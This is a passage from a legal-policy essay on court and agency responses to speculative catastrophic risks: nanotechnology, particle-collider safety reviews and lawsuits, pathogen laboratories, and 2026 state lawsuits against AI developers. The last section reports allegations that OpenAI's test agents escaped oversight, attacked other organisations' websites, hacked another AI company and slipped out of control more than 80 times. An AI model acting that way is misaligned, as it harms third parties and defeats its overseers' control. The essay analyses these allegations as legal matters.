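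The properties that make nanoparticles useful may also make them harmful. Chemical reactions happen at a particle's surface, and a gram of particles ten nanometres across has ten times the surface area of a gram of similar particles a hundred nanometres across. Lin reports that small particles can travel deep into the lungs and that some may reach the brain. Carbon nanotubes, which are extremely strong hollow fibres, physically resemble asbestos and have caused inflammation and cell damage in studies. Titanium dioxide nanoparticles have damaged genes and caused cancer in rodents. These findings did not establish how much danger people faced at ordinary levels of exposure, and in 2013 Lin thought the risk could not yet be estimated numerically.

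Gilligan, in *Flexibility, Clarity, and Legitimacy*, explains why the usual method of estimating a chemical's risk fails for nanomaterials. A regulator identifies a hazard, measures how the harm rises with the dose, measures how much people take in, and combines the results. But a change in a nanomaterial's size or shape can produce what is in effect a different substance, so a finding about one particle may not apply to another. A good product test can also miss a global harm that nobody thought to look for, as happened with Gilligan's example of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Their inventor demonstrated their safety by inhaling them, and they were indeed harmless to breathe. High in the atmosphere, however, a single chlorine atom from them could destroy as many as 100,000 molecules of ozone.

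Gilligan proposed that regulators require less caution for more valuable products. Society loses little by waiting for a better tennis racquet, so regulators could demand evidence of safety first, but they would move faster on an important medicine or a way of cleaning up pollution. He thought grey goo was too improbable and distant to influence rules for the next few decades.

Attention shifted toward the particles partly because they were already on sale, toxicologists could study them, and governments had agencies responsible for chemicals. Insurers feared that the particles would be another asbestos. Scientists also worried that their field would suffer the same fate as genetically modified food. The nanotechnology researcher Vicki Colvin, whom Reynolds quotes, told Congress in 2003 that the lack of public safety data had helped take that industry "from 'wow' to 'yuck' to 'bankrupt'".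 It was reasonable to give a present hazard priority over a hypothetical one, but molecular manufacturing dropped out of the discussion before anyone had established whether it was possible.

### What legislatures and agencies did

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became law in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. About $24.8 million of this, or 0.7 percent, was for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's share understates spending on safety, because other agencies could also fund safety research. Even so, Lin reports that the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, later found that many projects the government listed as safety research were really basic nanoscience.

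The Act also required officials to consider the ethical and social effects of the research, including its possible use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It required two one-time studies from the National Research Council. One was to determine whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, was a feasible way to make things. The other was to consider whether responsible development needed standards or guidelines for matters such as self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) objected that the feasibility study covered the wrong process, since self-assembly is not the machine-by-machine construction that Drexler had proposed.

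The council's committee looked at Drexler's idea anyway. It concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing might achieve, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Congress added no rules about replicators. Many of the Act's provisions never expire, but its spending authorisations ran only through 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The instructions for the two studies were still in the statute after Congress amended it in December 2022.

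The obvious American law for regulating nanoparticles was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, but Lin considers it badly suited to the job. Before the EPA could require a company to test a chemical, it had to write a rule, and to justify the rule it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it. The agency therefore often needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide such evidence. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but only about 15 percent of their notices contained any health or safety data. In 2008 the agency decided that a nanoscale version of an existing chemical was not new, which exempted many nanomaterials from the notice requirement. Companies also had to report any evidence of substantial risk that they came across, but a company that ran no tests had none to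 report.

The EPA then set up a voluntary reporting programme. Thirty-one companies supplied information on 132 materials, about a tenth of those the agency believed to be on the market. Much of this information left out toxicity and exposure, the two things a regulator most needs to know.

Berkeley, California, had already made reporting compulsory. In December 2006 the city began requiring businesses that made or used manufactured nanoparticles to disclose what they knew about the particles' toxicity and how they would handle them safely. The EPA issued its own reporting rule in January 2017. Companies had to report their nanoscale materials once, with whatever safety data they already had, and to give notice before making new forms. The rule did not require them to run tests. Since Congress strengthened the underlying law in 2016, the EPA has been able to order tests without first writing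 a rule.

The European Union made companies more responsible for providing safety data. To sell a substance under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, adopted in 2006, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of it a year must register it and supply safety data. This addresses the problem that sellers can benefit from not knowing a substance's risks. But the original law had no specific requirements for nanomaterials, and the EU's first ones took effect only in January 2020. None of these American or European measures restricts research into molecular manufacturing.

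### Evidence too early, action too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Wansley argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* that American administrative law makes this worse. To make a rule, an agency must publish a proposal, answer serious comments on it, show that the benefits justify the costs, and then defend its reasoning in court. Each step requires evidence that does not exist while the technology is new, and companies can add to the burden by flooding the agency with objections. So the agency waits for better evidence while the industry grows and customers get used to the product. By the time the agency can prove its case, the industry may be strong enough to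 defeat the rule.

Wansley admits that he cannot prove this in the abstract. He relies mainly on the examples of fracking and e-cigarettes, and mentions nanotechnology only as another candidate. The first half of his argument fits the EPA's record well. The agency planned to require tests on 15 to 20 nanomaterials in December 2010, and Lin found that it had not done so by the beginning of 2013. The second half fits less well, because the nanotechnology industry did not become too powerful to regulate. The EPA eventually issued the reporting rule, and the law behind it became stronger.

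Acting early has its own dangers, several of which Reynolds takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. When a statute demands very strict rules, an agency may issue hardly any. The US workplace safety agency, for example, had regulated only ten of the many toxic substances that workers handle. Strict rules for new products can also keep older and dirtier ones in use.

Wansley proposes letting an agency impose a temporary moratorium on a new technology while it organises experiments to find out how dangerous the technology is. When the experiments end, the agency must either write a rule or lift the moratorium. This could work for nanoparticles in sunscreen. As Wansley concedes, it is much less promising for catastrophic risks, because a controlled experiment, such as releasing replicators in some counties but not others, may be impossible or unethical.

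### Was waiting right?

Governments that refused to stop the research have a fair case. ETC wrongly predicted that the people who controlled the technology would be the ruling force in the world economy by 2015, and a ban on new nanomaterials would have delayed useful batteries, water filters and medical imaging. No health disaster on the scale of asbestos has come to light, but this is only mildly reassuring because asbestos took decades to kill people and many nanomaterials have not been in wide use for that long.

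The episode was almost no test of how to handle the catastrophic risk, though, because nobody built a self-replicating assembler. No agency had to detect one, decide whether it was dangerous or stop its maker. Public safety depended on a technical forecast that the machines were far off, which has been correct so far. The forecasters had specific reasons, so it would be unfair to call the outcome pure luck. But without a product to regulate, the outcome is very little evidence for waiting until a product causes harm.

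Existing nanotechnology products raised questions of ordinary toxicity, yet the American system went years without collecting basic information about them. A regulator can recover from such a delay if the harm builds up slowly and affects a limited number of people. With a replicator, or a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, the first clear evidence of harm might come too late to act on.

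Waiting is therefore safe only if someone can tell which dangers are remote, which is hard. In 2006, Gilligan classed both superintelligent machines and grey goo as science fiction that nanotechnology regulators could ignore for decades. Twenty years later, grey goo is still hypothetical, but American courts are considering requests to halt the development of new AI models.

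## Asking a judge to stop an experiment

A citizen who sues to stop a dangerous experiment usually gets an answer, because a judge must either hear the complaint or dismiss it, whereas a laboratory or regulator may never reply to a letter. Johnson has argued in detail for using lawsuits against research that might cause a catastrophe. He started from two particle colliders whose opponents went to court, and worked out how a judge might assess a danger that hardly any judge can understand.

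### Two colliders and their safety reports

Brookhaven National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical specks of an unknown kind of matter. A strangelet could conceivably convert the ordinary matter around it into more of the same. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but reporters started asking about it.

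According to Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the disaster could happen only if strangelets existed, lasted long enough and carried a negative charge (atomic nuclei would repel positive ones), and if RHIC could make them. A strangelet might then grow for years until the Earth was a ball about a hundred metres across. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, and by the end of September 1999 they had "firmly excluded" the danger on theoretical grounds. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, concluded separately that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

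Both teams also relied on cosmic rays, fast particles that have been hitting the Moon and one another for billions of years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably have been destroyed by now. The argument is good, but both teams made mistakes with the numbers. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent showed that the CERN team's calculation allowed a high probability of destruction over a long run. Under one cautious set of assumptions, the Brookhaven team could show only that the risk was below a certain ceiling, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson put that ceiling at one in 5,000 in 2009, and at one in 10,000 in 2016. These figures were upper limits rather than estimates, and the team had other reasons to think the true risk was far smaller, but few people outside physics would call either figure comfortable. The team lowered the ceiling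 after Kent's criticism, and RHIC started up in 2000.

The Brookhaven report had dismissed the risk of black holes because no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make one. But in 2001 theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, could make a black hole every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN study in 2003 accepted the possibility but concluded that the black holes would evaporate almost immediately, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 and nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind that prediction, co-wrote a paper calling the process an open question. He later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

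CERN then wanted an argument that would hold even if the black holes lasted. Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN, published one in 2008. If there are many hidden dimensions, a black hole would take billions of years to threaten the Earth. With only one hidden dimension, it might take as little as 300,000 years, so for such cases they went back to cosmic rays. The Earth's survival was not enough evidence, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet, whereas two beams meeting head-on might leave one behind. Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop such fast black holes, and found eight suitable white dwarfs, the collapsed remains of stars. Since these stars still exist, black holes of this kind either do not form or do no harm. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that smaller black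 holes might pass through even a white dwarf. Giddings and Mangano answered another of his arguments but not this one.

Johnson argues that physicists have repeatedly given an airtight assurance, quietly abandoned it and offered another with equal conviction. CERN's scientific policy committee instead thought that each study had added a layer of safety to the earlier ones. Scientists should change an argument when the theory changes, so the changes alone prove little. The conclusion, however, seems never to have been in doubt, which is more worrying. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the 2008 safety review, calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion". He said this was because the cosmic-ray argument disposed of every new speculation.

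### Sancho v. Department of Energy

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory", sued in federal court in Hawaii without a lawyer. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to prepare a study of likely effects, called an environmental impact statement, before taking a major action that significantly affects the environment. The US government had helped pay for the LHC without publishing one. The plaintiffs wanted a statement, and wanted the collider kept off until it was published.

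Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction. NEPA covers only major federal actions, and she found the American role in the project too small to qualify. The United States had contributed about $531 million to a machine that cost $5.84 billion by the government's figures, and did not control CERN. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

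In August 2010, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, finding that Wagner lacked standing. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury. Even if it had, they reasoned, the government's failure to write an impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction, and an order against the government would not stop CERN.

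Neither court ruled on the danger. Gillmor's ground would still allow a suit against an experiment that the US government runs itself. The Ninth Circuit's first ground is a much bigger obstacle for future plaintiffs, because any fear of an unprecedented disaster is speculative until it happens.

European courts also refused to intervene. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency halt in a short email, without giving reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the merits in 2010, when it rejected a complaint seeking to make the German government use its CERN membership against the LHC. The judges held that, however great the feared damage, the complainant had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the damage, and that general distrust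 of established physics was not enough.

### The injunction test

A plaintiff who gets past these obstacles will usually ask first for a preliminary injunction, since a trial may take years and the experiment may be over by then. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show that he is likely to win the case, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours him, and that the order is in the public interest. These requirements work tolerably well in a case like *Winter*, but each is hard to apply when the alleged harm is the death of everyone.

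The plaintiff is unlikely to win unless the defendant is breaking a law. Johnson thinks that where no statute applies, a court can forbid an activity because it is unreasonably dangerous. His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A railway wanted to stop a mining company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a Kentucky mountainside above its track. The trial judge heard equal numbers of experts on each side and refused, because a landslide would kill someone only if a train was passing. The appeals court reversed him, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

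The case offers weaker support than the quotation suggests. Mountainsides are known to collapse, and the trial judge had found some slipping probable, so only the timing was in doubt. With the colliders, the mechanism itself was in doubt. An older New York case, *Brennan v. Gellick* (1892), may be a better guide to how judges behave. The court let a builder go on blasting rock although he had already damaged the house next door, because forbidding it would have ended public improvements in the city. It invited the neighbour to come back with better evidence, but that option is of little use when the feared harm is extinction.

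The plaintiff must then persuade the judge that his case will probably succeed. Some courts have required only that he raise "serious questions" when the hardships tip sharply in his favour, and Johnson builds his analysis on this easier test. Courts have disagreed since *Winter* about whether it still applies. It may not help the plaintiff much anyway, because the judge must still decide whether a question about hidden dimensions is serious. Ellis suspected that even well-educated physicists from other specialities might not be able to follow the Giddings and Mangano paper, and the hearing can take place ten days after the defendant learns of the request.

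The end of the world would be irreparable harm, but *Winter* also requires the harm to be likely. The justices rejected a lower standard that required only a possibility of harm. Read literally, this would prevent a judge from stopping an experiment with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everybody. If judges read the requirement as loosely as the Kentucky judges did, almost any imaginable danger would satisfy it. The test makes no provision for a harm that is improbable but intolerable, and the justices were not thinking of such a harm when they wrote it.

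In deciding on an injunction, a judge compares the hardships to each side. Stopping the LHC would have idled thousands of people and a machine costing perhaps $10 billion, and delayed discoveries for years. The possible harm from letting it run was the loss of the planet. If the judge ignores the probability of that loss, the plaintiff always wins. Discounting the loss by its probability makes the answer depend on a figure the parties dispute, and Johnson shows that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

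The public interest adds little in the collider cases, because a disaster would kill the plaintiff along with everyone else. It matters more for pathogen research, where people may die whether the judge stops the experiment or allows it, and the test provides no way to choose between the two.

England has a similar remedy, the *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunction, and Arvidsson examined the question under English law in a 2023 thesis. The traditional standard is demanding. In 1893 a judge refused to stop Manchester from building a smallpox hospital because the objectors had not shown a strong probability that the harm they feared would occur. Later judges have been more flexible. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1975) the Court of Appeal treated the necessary degree of probability as depending on what justice required in the circumstances. An English plaintiff could therefore argue that a graver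 harm should need less proof. But to get a temporary order, he would normally have to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turned out to be wrong, and few private citizens could afford to make that promise to a large laboratory.

### Expert witnesses who belong to the field

Judges normally turn to experts when they face a question they cannot answer. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony out of court. It suggested they consider whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether the field generally accepts it.

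Testing cannot settle this dispute. The critics could prove their theory only if the disaster they predict happened, which would destroy the court too. Running the machine safely would not fully prove CERN's theory either, because a slow-growing black hole might sit unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time. Nobody can calculate an error rate for predictions about an event that has never happened.

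Peer review seems at first to favour CERN. A leading journal published Giddings and Mangano's paper, while two journals rejected one by Otto Rössler, a German pioneer of chaos theory. Rössler had calculated that the world might end little more than five years after the LHC's first full-power collisions. Plaga posted his paper online without formal review. Johnson argues that posting a paper where specialists can criticise it serves the same purpose as such review. That is reasonable for Plaga, whose paper got a detailed reply within 19 days. The argument helps Rössler less, because the specialist who examined his reasoning found it invalid and internally inconsistent, although CERN had asked that specialist to comment.

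General acceptance is the hardest of these to apply. The physicists who accepted CERN's conclusion belonged to the same community whose judgement the plaintiffs were challenging. About half the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research, and the rest know those who do. The criterion is also circular, because if most physicists had believed the critics, nobody would have built the collider or needed to sue.

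Physicists sometimes answer that they have children too. Johnson replies that nobody suspects them of wanting to destroy the Earth. The question is whether people who have spent twenty years on an experiment would accept a slightly larger risk than their neighbours would, and the "comfortable" margin at Brookhaven suggests that some might. But he goes too far in concluding that agreement among particle physicists means next to nothing. Their shared interest weakens their testimony, but they also had the best chance of noticing a real danger and a strong personal reason to mention it.

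### Judging the people instead of the physics

Johnson's solution is for the judge to assess how far to trust the people who did the physics, rather than the physics itself. Judges do this every day with witnesses. His model is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that damaged the spacecraft.

The judge would first consider the underlying theory, which deserves less confidence if it is new or if specialists are still publishing papers for and against it. The judge would then examine the particular safety study. A long chain of reasoning with many untested assumptions is more likely to contain a mistake, especially if few qualified people have had reason to look for one. Next, the judge would consider pressures on the authors, such as deadlines, money already spent and the ridicule dissenters face. Finally,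 the judge would ask who employed the authors and what they stood to lose by reaching the opposite conclusion. *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson, 2021) added the possibility of outright fraud. Lawyers could demand internal documents and question scientists under oath, so the judge would see much more than the published papers.

CERN's 2008 safety assessment shows what this would involve. Five physicists, all from CERN's own theory division, wrote it and relied on the paper by Giddings and Mangano. The central argument was new, and Ellis, one of the five, called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject". Part of the argument depended on the eight white dwarfs, and the only observations cited for five of them came from a single 2007 paper. The astronomers had no reason to expect that anyone would use their data to assess the safety of a machine.

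CERN was also under obvious pressure, because it had committed most of its resources to the LHC and was within months of switching it on. Ellis called the critics "nuts" in a talk to colleagues. The safety conclusion also became more certain as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance". The safety group found "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee above it excluded "any possibility" of danger.

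Mangano and Giddings both had ties to CERN. Mangano worked there, and in 2006 CERN had approved a visiting post for Giddings, which he took up in 2009. Johnson says a drug company that tested its own product this way would cause a scandal. His preliminary assessment "looks unpromising for CERN", but he thinks the chance of disaster is very slim and takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider.

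This is a good way to find out whether an assurance deserves trust, but it reveals much less about the danger itself, because a biased team can be right. It also lacks a threshold for issuing an injunction. Almost every large laboratory relies on its own staff to assess its safety, so a judge who issued an injunction whenever the assessors weren't independent would close a great many laboratories.

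The method would be easier to defend with a milder remedy. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who criticised the RHIC reports, suggested having one team assess an experiment as objectively as possible while another tried to prove it dangerous. Plaga proposed raising the LHC's power in small steps. A judge who distrusted CERN's report could have ordered a similar measure, which would have hindered physics far less than a permanent ban.

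Johnson also meant his method for future disputes over viruses, nanotechnology and AI, and it may suit some of these fields better than it suited particle colliders. The LHC's prominent critics all came from outside particle physics, which made it hard for a judge to take them seriously. In AI and pathogen research, well-qualified insiders disagree in public, so a court could hear competent witnesses on both sides. A company's internal messages about a risk might also reveal more than anything in a physics paper.

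### Agencies that judge their own experiments

The Department of Energy was both running the RHIC experiment and deciding whether it was safe enough. American courts normally defer to agencies on technical questions, partly because agencies have expertise. Johnson argues that deference makes little sense when the agency is running the experiment. The agency then has the same interests as any company that wants to go ahead, and it has more legal protection.

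The government is immune from suit unless Congress has agreed otherwise, and neither of the main exceptions fits a request to stop an experiment. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for damages but not injunctions, and it excludes decisions that involve an official's discretion, such as how much risk to accept. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge agency decisions, but Congress designed it mainly for rules and rulings. Its general wording could cover an experiment, though a reluctant judge can easily find a reason not to apply it. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before government science had grown to its present size.

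The result is a double standard. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the government went ahead with RHIC even though, under one model, the upper limit on the chance of killing everybody was about a hundred times higher.

Johnson's other example is the Cassini spacecraft, which NASA launched towards Saturn in October 1997 with 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238 to power its instruments. Thin clothing stops the plutonium's radiation, but inhaling it may cause cancer. NASA had sealed the plutonium into tough pellets in case the launch failed. The greater worry was the flyby in August 1999, when Cassini was to swing back past the Earth at 42,300 miles an hour to gain speed. If it strayed into the atmosphere, the pellets would not survive and the plutonium would spread around the world as fine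 dust.

A similar accident had already happened in 1964, when a navigation satellite failed to reach orbit and its 2.2 pounds of plutonium burned up in the atmosphere. NASA had intended the plutonium to burn up if the launch failed, on the theory that spreading it worldwide was better than dropping it on one population. Johnson scales down NASA's own figures for Cassini to attribute 152 deaths to the accident, though nobody could identify any of them among ordinary cancers.

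NASA put the chance of a Cassini accident during the swing-by at less than one in a million, and its figures implied about 5,000 deaths if one occurred. Outside scientists estimated 200,000, one million and 40 million deaths, a range that suggests nobody knew how many people would die. NASA had also put the chance of a fatal software error at three in a trillion. Cassini passed safely, but a few weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units and the rest used metric ones. That loss makes three in a trillion very hard to believe, though it does not show that Cassini was dangerous.

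Johnson wants judges to be able to review decisions like NASA's launch of Cassini without deferring to the agency, though he does not claim that NASA should have kept Cassini on the ground. He considers political control a poor substitute because elected officials have trouble taking seriously a danger that sounds like science fiction.

### Suing for an environmental review

The public could argue about NASA's figures because NEPA required the agency to publish them. The same law has given opponents of risky research their most useful way to challenge it in court. They only have to prove that the responsible agency failed to examine an experiment's dangers properly, not that the experiment is dangerous.

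*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) is an example of a court halting an experiment. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria that they had genetically altered to reduce frost damage. NIH, whose recombinant DNA rules governed the work, approved it. A group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington found that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The judges kept the experiment on hold until NIH had made an adequate assessment. But they lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms. The potato trial went ahead in 1987, without reported harm.

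A later dispute over pathogens shows the limits of going to court. In 2003 a citizens' group called Tri-Valley CAREs sued over a planned laboratory at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where scientists would handle agents such as anthrax and plague. The Department of Energy had decided after a short assessment that it did not need a full impact statement. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit told the department to consider the possibility of a terrorist attack. The department did so, reached the same conclusion and opened the laboratory in 2008. The group sued again and lost its appeal in 2012. The lawsuits made officials consider a serious danger they had left out, but did not give anybody outside the department a say in whether the laboratory should open.

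By design, NEPA requires agencies to review the environmental effects of an action before they take it, but doesn't stop them from acting badly afterwards. Courts have also been especially reluctant to second-guess that review when the subject is scientific. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Johnson thinks experts deserve the least deference on such predictions, because nobody has reliable numbers for them.

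The Supreme Court widened this deference in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency in charge had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The justices reversed that decision without dissent. The majority held that judges must defer substantially to an agency on how much detail to include and how far to trace a project's consequences. It also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that a flawed statement does not automatically invalidate the approval that depends on it.

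A suit like Rifkin's might still succeed, because NIH had neglected the main danger of the experiment it was approving. The Livermore group's 2006 victory looks less secure, because whether to consider a terrorist attack on a laboratory is arguably a decision about how far to trace consequences, and judges must now largely leave such decisions to the agency. The ruling also makes Johnson's proposal for review without deference harder to achieve through NEPA, so the proposal would probably require a new statute.

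### Competence, frivolous suits and reach

The most common objection is that judges do not understand science. Johnson answers that when a case is dominated by uncertainty, specialists cannot calculate the risk rigorously either, so a generalist who examines how they reached their opinion may do better. He is about half right. A judge can easily discover that five CERN physicists assessed CERN's collider. But in some of their calculations, Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would absorb protons and neutrons but not electrons. A judge can identify that assumption but needs somebody who knows the physics to say whether it matters.

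Frivolous suits are also a danger. Johnson admits that if judges stopped whatever they could not understand, anybody could halt any sufficiently complicated research. Halting research this way would do real harm. When Congress cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion, many physicists lost their jobs and had few others to apply for. American rules offer some protection, because a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. But for a project the size of the LHC, a realistic sum would stop serious plaintiffs as well as cranks, and judges often ask for very little in environmental cases. The German judges used a better filter by requiring a conceivable mechanism before considering the size of the loss. That test would exclude plaintiffs who merely distrust scientists, though Plaga's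 argument might have passed it.

Finally, a court must have power over the defendant. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from suit in both countries and let it make its own arrangements for arbitration. Johnson thinks an American court could still hear a case, for instance in Illinois, where a national laboratory processes LHC data for CERN. This is doubtful, because a claim generally has to arise from or relate to the defendant's activities in the state, and any black holes would be made in the collider near Geneva. Even if he is right, an Illinois judge could not send anyone there to shut it down. Jurisdiction is a smaller problem with American AI developers and pathogen laboratories, which have no such treaty protection.

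## Lawsuits over AI development and pathogen research

Between June and November 2026, ten states and four nonprofit groups sued American AI developers and asked judges to restrict how the companies build new models. These plaintiffs were in a stronger position than the opponents of the colliders had been, because state attorneys general have large legal staffs and the authority to sue on the public's behalf, and all the plaintiffs could cite things that AI systems had already done. As of mid-November, none was known to have obtained an order restricting development.

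### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June in rural Highlands County. The complaint was mainly about ChatGPT as a consumer product. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint accused the company of misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young users. Florida also asked the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a public right.

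OpenAI first tried to move the case to federal court. A defendant can usually do this if the case depends on federal law, and one of Florida's ten counts accused OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without the parental consent that a federal privacy rule requires. Florida answered that it had sued only under state law and had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The dispute over courts had taken more than two months.

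On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

To justify the limit on development, Florida cited several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked or entered other organisations' computer systems. It also cited Altman's public support for slowing down, and argued that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But Altman had welcomed coordination among several companies, which does not mean he would accept a limit on OpenAI alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made much the same point when he offered to work with states on policies for "the entire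 AI industry – not just one company".

The vagueness of the request may be a bigger problem for Florida. An injunction has to state what the defendant may not do. A requirement for independent guardrails doesn't specify who counts as independent, what they would test or which results would allow training to go ahead. A judge who granted the order would have to answer these questions, or appoint somebody to answer them, with no statute to follow.

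Pusateri also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California's later complaint dates the announcement to 25 September, three days before Florida's motion, and the end of the pause to 1 October. American courts generally do not treat a voluntary halt as the end of a dispute if the defendant can start again, as OpenAI did after six days. Claims Journal reported on 13 November that Florida's motion was still pending.

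### Eight more states, then California

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana, and calls the effort bipartisan. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, for example that it encourages delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. But the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint, quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

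The states relied on their consumer protection laws, which had recently worked well against another technology company, Meta. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over social media and children. The same month, New Mexico won an order for Meta to pay $567 million to remedy a public nuisance. Consumer protection laws are attractive because a state can usually sue over a misleading statement without finding a customer who lost money by believing it.

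But they are an awkward way to control research. If Iowa proves that OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing, the natural remedy is an order to stop exaggerating or to do the testing. How ChatGPT talks to teenagers has little to do with self-improving models, so a judge could agree with the states about teenagers and refuse their other requests. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said a review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the worst known incident, in July, when its agents hacked another AI company.

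California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about that incident and others like it. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction and calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". This is shrewd because it makes the case resemble one against a company that let something dangerous out of its factory, and California can win it without proving anything about superintelligence.

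California also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety policy. If that argument succeeds, a company that publishes such a policy and ignores it could be liable for misleading the public, so following the policy would no longer be purely voluntary. However, companies could protect themselves by promising less in their policies.

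The state wants an injunction, repayment of profits, an end to the alleged nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation, but the injunction matters more to a company of OpenAI's size. The suit could also force OpenAI to produce documents. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and a judge can punish a litigant who withholds evidence.

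### The request to freeze five developers

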